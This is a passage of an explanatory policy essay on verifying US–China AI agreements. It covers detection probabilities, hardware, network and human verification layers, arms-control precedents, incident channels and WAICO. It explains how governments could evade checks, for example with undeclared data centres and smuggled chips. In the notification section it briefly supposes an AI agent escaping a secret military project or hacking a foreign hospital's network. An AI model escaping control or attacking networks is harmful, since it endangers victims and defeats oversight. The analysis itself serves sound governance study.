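In the earlier weak-court example, a government gains 10 by waiving a safety rule and expects to lose 5. Suppose 6 of the 10 come from fear that a rival is building the same grid-breaking model, and 4 from the model's usefulness. If the rival holds back, the benefit *B* falls to 4, which is less than the expected loss of 5, so the government does better to keep its rule.

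The government can't be sure that the rival is holding back. If it thinks the probability is *v*, then

B = 4 + 6 × (1 − v)

It keeps the rule only if *B* is below 5, so *v* must be above five-sixths, about 83 per cent. Each side therefore needs good evidence about the other and a reason to fear getting caught itself.

Mutual restraint can also make cheating more tempting. A government that wants to dominate its rival would gain more from the grid-breaking model if nobody else had one. Suppose being the only one to have it is worth 14. Even if detection were certain, the foreign penalty of 10 and the domestic penalty of 2 would total only 12, so the government would cheat. The agreement might still hold if the rival could catch up quickly and erase the advantage, but the rival would have to detect the cheating early to do so.

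Verification also has to work when the state itself is cheating. A government that hides a training run can protect it with the same inspectors, police and tax officials that a company would have to get past, and can decide which foreigners get visas. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore assumes that the people trying to defeat the checks are "well-resourced state actors". Scher and Thiergart wrote the survey at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans.

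### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, consider rules for computing on a large scale, which they define as thousands of AI chips running for several months. Each country would declare its large data centres and what it did with them. Inspectors would then have to confirm four things:

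1. The chips did the work that the country declared.
2. The resulting models follow the agreed rules, for example by passing a safety test.
3. The declared data centres did no other large jobs.
4. The country has no large data centres that it failed to declare.

A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of catching a violation inside a declared data centre but only a 40 per cent chance of finding a secret data centre, the government will build a secret one. The probability of detection, *p*, is then 40 per cent, however good the other checks are.

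### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. Each could in principle confirm all four things, so a treaty that used several would have backups.

The chips could record their own work. A feature called secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, which could sign a record of the code and data used to produce each model. Inspectors could also test a model inside a protected part of the chip without seeing its weights. A stricter design would make chips stop working unless they regularly received permission, so even a secret data centre would be of little use. Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced versions of some of these features, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tested some with Anthropic.

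These features would have to survive attacks by a government that holds the chips in its own buildings. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Hardware flaws often cannot be fixed after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China would also have to trust features designed by Nvidia, a company its internet regulator has already questioned about possible hidden functions.

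Network taps, which sit outside the chips, copy a random sample of the data that chips or servers send each other, and inspectors compare it with the declared work. Engineers could fit taps to existing chips, although the strongest versions need redesigned equipment. Researchers still have to work out how to confirm from this data that a data centre did only what its owner claimed, and a government might disguise forbidden work as permitted work. It might also suspect that the taps were being used to spy on it. To reassure both sides, Baker and colleagues suggest using simple, published designs that each side can inspect and taking apart a random sample of the devices.

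Sensors could measure the chips' electricity use, heat and electromagnetic signals. If a data centre is secretly doing extra work, it may use too much power or take suspiciously long to finish its declared jobs. Inspectors would also rerun random segments of the declared training on computers that both sides trust. If 1 per cent of the segments are false and inspectors rerun 200, they have an 87 per cent chance of picking at least one false one.

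But a government may be able to invent segments that seem to reproduce correctly, and sensor readings are never exact. In a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips, a 5 per cent margin of error could hide the work of 5,000 chips. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 5,000 chips could do more than four times the computation used to train DeepSeek's V3 in 90 days of running. The sensors and trusted computers still have to be built, and the analysis has unsolved technical problems.

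The other three layers rely on people. A whistleblower programme would let engineers report violations privately to inspectors, but only on a narrow list of subjects, to protect other secrets. It needs no new technology, but its success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal or frightened they are. The secrecy laws and travel restrictions that keep Chinese engineers from warning the public would also discourage them from using it. If AI systems take over much of the work, fewer people will know enough to report anything.

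Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies between their accounts. Arms inspectors have long done this, so it could start soon. However, a government can coach the staff or choose people who lie well. Better lie detectors might help, though a repressive government could misuse them against its own citizens.

Each country's intelligence agencies could look for violations through spies, hacking and intercepted messages. They already do this kind of work and don't need the other side's consent. But their findings are hard to use in a dispute, because publishing the evidence may expose its source, and other countries may not believe an accusation without evidence.

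Baker and colleagues think the three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. They expect governments could evade the technical layers until researchers make much more progress. The paper is an early version that had not been formally peer reviewed, and much of its optimism about the technical layers depends on designs that nobody has tested against a determined state.

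### Three checks that one government can defeat

Suppose inspectors use chip records, network taps and power sensors, and each method misses 30 per cent of violations. If the methods fail independently, the chance that all three miss a given violation is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent.

But all three are installed in declared data centres, so a government could defeat them together by putting smuggled chips in a building it had not declared. If it has a 20 per cent chance of managing this, the chance that it escapes detection becomes

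0.2 + 0.8 × 0.027 ≈ 0.22

or 22 per cent, about eight times as high. A fourth check of the same kind would reduce it only to 20.6 per cent. Halving the government's chance of hiding a data centre would reduce it to about 12 per cent.

Inspectors therefore gain most from checks that the host government does not control. Baker and colleagues propose tracking chips from the factory to their destruction, which could reveal whether any are missing. Many of the records for chips made in Taiwan would be outside China, but for chips that Huawei makes in China, the factory, the records and the data centre would all be under the same government. Interviews, whistleblower programmes and local auditors have a similar weakness, because the same police can intimidate everyone who takes part.

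### What inspectors could do now

Scher and Thiergart are more willing to rely on conventional inspection. Inspectors could already visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. The more access a government gave them, the less verification would depend on technology that does not yet exist. Like Baker and colleagues, they would focus on tracking chips, because a secret data centre may be hard to find and the training of a single model can be split among many small ones.

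Another proposal is to limit how quickly groups of chips can communicate with the outside. A group of 128 chips might have fast connections to each other but a slow connection to everything else. Answering customers' questions mostly involves sending out text, which takes up little space, whereas splitting a training run across groups involves exchanging huge updates. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one full update stored at two bytes per parameter is 200 gigabytes. Sending it at 10 megabytes a second would take more than five hours, and a training run can need many thousands of updates. But developers are finding ways to send fewer or smaller updates, so inspectors would have to keep tightening the limit.

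Two of their other ideas depend on progress in AI. An AI system that both governments trusted could examine secret models and report only whether they complied. Developers could also train models to refuse to help anyone break an international agreement. Scher and Thiergart think the second is probably feasible for today's models after a few years of work, but could be extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

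They think that, with enough political will, countries could probably verify many agreements even very soon. They also say that most of the methods they survey need years of research first, so an early agreement would depend heavily on allowing inspectors inside, which an authoritarian government is likely to resist most.

### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025 MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Like ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, the treaty would halt the most dangerous development, but it relies much more on international verification. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Developers could do runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ if they declared them and accepted monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be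 in a monitored facility.

The limits are strict by current standards, as the following comparison shows. The last column assumes the same 40 per cent efficiency as before.

| Calculations | What the figure refers to | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Monitoring begins under MIRI's draft | 7 hours |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's draft bans anything larger | 29 days |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Estimated training of DeepSeek's V3 | 95 days |
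| 10²⁵ | EU presumes systemic risk | 289 days |
| 10²⁶ | A threshold in China's proposed export controls | 8 years |

A developer could exceed MIRI's limit by running 1,000 chips for just over a month. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for larger violations, so some sensors might not detect this one. The rule about small groups of chips is meant to address this problem, since 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ calculations. But inspectors would then have to monitor universities and small companies as well as the few frontier developers.

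A fixed limit also becomes weaker as training methods improve. If developers needed only a third as much computation each year to reach the same ability, then after three years a permitted run of 10²⁴ calculations could match a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ using the original methods. MIRI's draft would therefore restrict research that makes training more efficient. This restriction would be much harder to check than a chip count, because a researcher can work on an idea with a notebook or a few computers. It would also give an authoritarian government an internationally approved reason to watch its scientists.

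Verification is weaker still for models that already exist. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, and Baker and colleagues accept that most of their methods may miss small-scale use. Inspectors might catch a country training the grid-breaking model, but they would probably never know if the armed forces got a copy and ran it on a few servers.

### Lessons from arms control

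The United States verified an agreement with the Soviet Union even though the Soviet Union had no independent courts. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Inspectors watched the destruction and could also visit other sites. They named a site after arriving in the country, and the host then had nine hours to take them there.

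American inspectors also monitored a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years. The factory had made one of the banned missiles and still made a permitted one that looked similar, so the inspectors checked what came out. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. This worked partly because both leaderships wanted the agreement and each had to accept the inspections it demanded of the other. It also helped that missiles are large and easy to count. AI chips can be counted too, but a model's weights fit on a few storage drives.

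The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States, relying on its own intelligence, accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and there were no longer any inspectors who could settle the dispute. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

Inspectors who check only what a government declares can miss a secret programme, as happened in Iraq. In the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and accounted for the material there, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme partly in other buildings on the same site. Inspectors learned the programme's full extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991 and had to give them much wider access. In 1997 the IAEA approved a stronger model agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared activity. An AI treaty that covered only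 declared data centres would have the same weakness as the earlier inspections in Iraq.

Accurate verification did not protect Iraq in 2003. Early that year the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and the United States invaded anyway. Other governments could conclude that complying will not protect them, which weakens a treaty. Delisting a company from a stock exchange even though its government has let inspectors in weakens a treaty in the same way.

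Inspections exposed North Korea's nuclear violations but did not stop it from building a bomb. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but chemical analysis of samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times. The agency asked to inspect two more sites. North Korea refused, and a decade of crises and partial agreements followed. It expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In the commitment condition, *p* was high but *e*, the foreign penalty, was too small or too uncertain to change the decision. A treaty can count a refusal to admit inspectors as a violation, as Baker and colleagues suggest, but its members still have to act on the violation.

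The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, had no inspections. The Soviet Union helped create it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments did not grasp the size of the programme until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

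Biology resembles AI in that the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon, just as the same data centre can train a harmless chatbot or a tool for attacking power grids. Inspectors therefore have to know what people are doing inside the building. The Soviet biological weapons programme also suggests that a defector can expose violations that a treaty fails to catch, though Vladimir Pasechnik defected some 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

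### What the United States and China have agreed

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed.

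Trump and Xi revived the idea in May 2026, and in Washington that September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

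These steps ask very different things of a government, as the table shows.

| Step | What each government has to do | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Talk | Compare views on risks and safety methods | Agreed |
| Notification | Tell the other side about serious incidents | Channel agreed in principle |
| Verified limits | Accept a rule and let outsiders check compliance | None agreed |

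Before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the Chinese account reported by Global Times (2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump told reporters that safety measures, "at least on a minimal basis", were a good thing. Asked what this meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

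The most specific claim came from Bessent the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he described an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. At one point he said this covered "any military decisions", but he also spoke of "major" military actions and operations, which would exclude many smaller decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

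Even a written version of the understanding would be hard to verify. An inspector can't tell from a missile strike whether an officer studied the target for an hour or approved a computer's suggestion in two seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a computer's recommendations. The understanding may still be useful if it leads each military to write stricter orders for its officers.

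### Why notification begins at home

A government can report only the incidents it knows about. Paul Triolo, whose work on Chinese AI policy was cited earlier, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to their governments. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and each would probably need technical staff to handle the reports.

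Neither the United States nor China has quite the incident-reporting rules it needs. California requires large developers to report certain serious incidents to the state, but there is no general federal duty to report. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but those rules deal mainly with harm to an operator's own systems and data. A Chinese developer whose AI agent had broken into a foreign hospital's network might argue that they did not apply.

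A warning can stall even between friendly countries, as OpenAI's late email to Australia showed. In the earlier example of a Chinese developer, a bad result had a 41 per cent chance of reaching the country's leaders. If they passed on half of the bad results they heard about, the other country would learn of about one in five.

Governments also have mixed incentives to share what they know. If a country's AI agent accidentally attacks an American power company, its government has a strong reason to call Washington before the Americans mistake the attack for an act of war. It has much less reason to call if the agent escaped from a secret military project, or if the Americans are unlikely to find out whose agent it was.

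The response to the Chernobyl disaster offers a precedent. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. Within five months of the disaster, countries had adopted a convention requiring governments to give early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. The convention is easier to enforce than a similar agreement on AI would be, because other countries can detect radiation that crosses their borders. An AI agent's attack may leave traces in the victim's computer records, but investigators can take weeks to work out where the attack came from.

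A channel is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel would be more reliable if technical staff used it every week for small incidents, because a call during a crisis would then be routine and would not need a political decision.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization and the United Nations

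China has also created its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed the agreement on 16 July 2026. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports that the number had reached 38 by November and that China was the first to ratify.

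WAICO's members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. No member of the G7 group of rich democracies or the European Union was among the first 29, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. Oman and Iran were among the 37 members listed in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, the two Gulf states that matter most for frontier AI, were not, and both depend on American chips.

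Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. WAICO deals only with civilian AI, so an army's use of the grid-breaking model would be outside its scope. It will match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, help members build their skills, and align their strategies, rules and technical standards. Under the agreement, members will address AI risks together, but the listed functions do not include inspection.

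WAICO could still influence safety through technical standards, because many of its members have little AI industry of their own and may adopt whatever it recommends. Its council tries to decide by consensus, but if that fails, it can act with a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. If all 38 countries ratify, a meeting would need 26 of them, and 18 votes could then decide a question. Standards modelled on China's chatbot rules would spread tests for political content and leave out tests for catastrophic risk. But WAICO could also bring China's newer work on AI agents to a wide audience.

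Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes the organisation's first summit in Beijing, where an Iranian official urged countries to counter the military use of AI. WAICO could do little about military use under its current agreement.

The United Nations has two new AI bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments, first met in July 2026. Magliveras says neither can produce binding law, and that no treaty to regulate AI is under discussion at the UN. The panel may still be useful for verification. If scientists from rival countries could agree on which test results show a real danger, negotiators would have specific results to write into a rule.

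### The prospects for verified limits

Many observers of the talks expect little more than notification. In the AFP report carried by The Straits Times, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former American official quoted by VOA, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. American policy is also an obstacle, since Trump has declared that he opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI.

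Others see a practical problem in how both governments are organised. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the officials who understand frontier models are not the ones with the power to control them. America's main testing body, CAISI, cannot block a release, and in April 2026 the White House pushed out the agency's new head after four days. Building two agencies that can agree on what a test result means takes much longer than announcing a dialogue.

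Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, thinks the two countries can cooperate on practical matters while they compete. Xiao works at Tsinghua University, which has held unofficial talks with Brookings on AI and national security for seven years. Edelman, an American participant, says in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that the talks rest on mutual interest and that the two governments do not trust each other. The 1987 missile treaty supports their view, since it came only four years after one of the most dangerous periods of the Cold War.

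The sceptics have the better case on limits for military AI, because each side wants the capability and neither could tell whether the other was using it. The optimists have a stronger case on dangers that both governments want to prevent. Asia Society suggests that biological and nuclear misuse by third parties may be the easiest place to start. Since 2024, American nuclear laboratories have tested whether Anthropic's models would help users with nuclear weapons, and have worked with the company to develop a filter that detects requests for such help. Chinese experts could learn how to build a similar filter without learning how to make a nuclear weapon.

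Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. To make the incident channel work, their officials could begin by agreeing on what counts as an incident and naming the people who will answer the phone. Both steps are much easier than negotiating inspections, and neither requires one government to trust what the other says about its own models.
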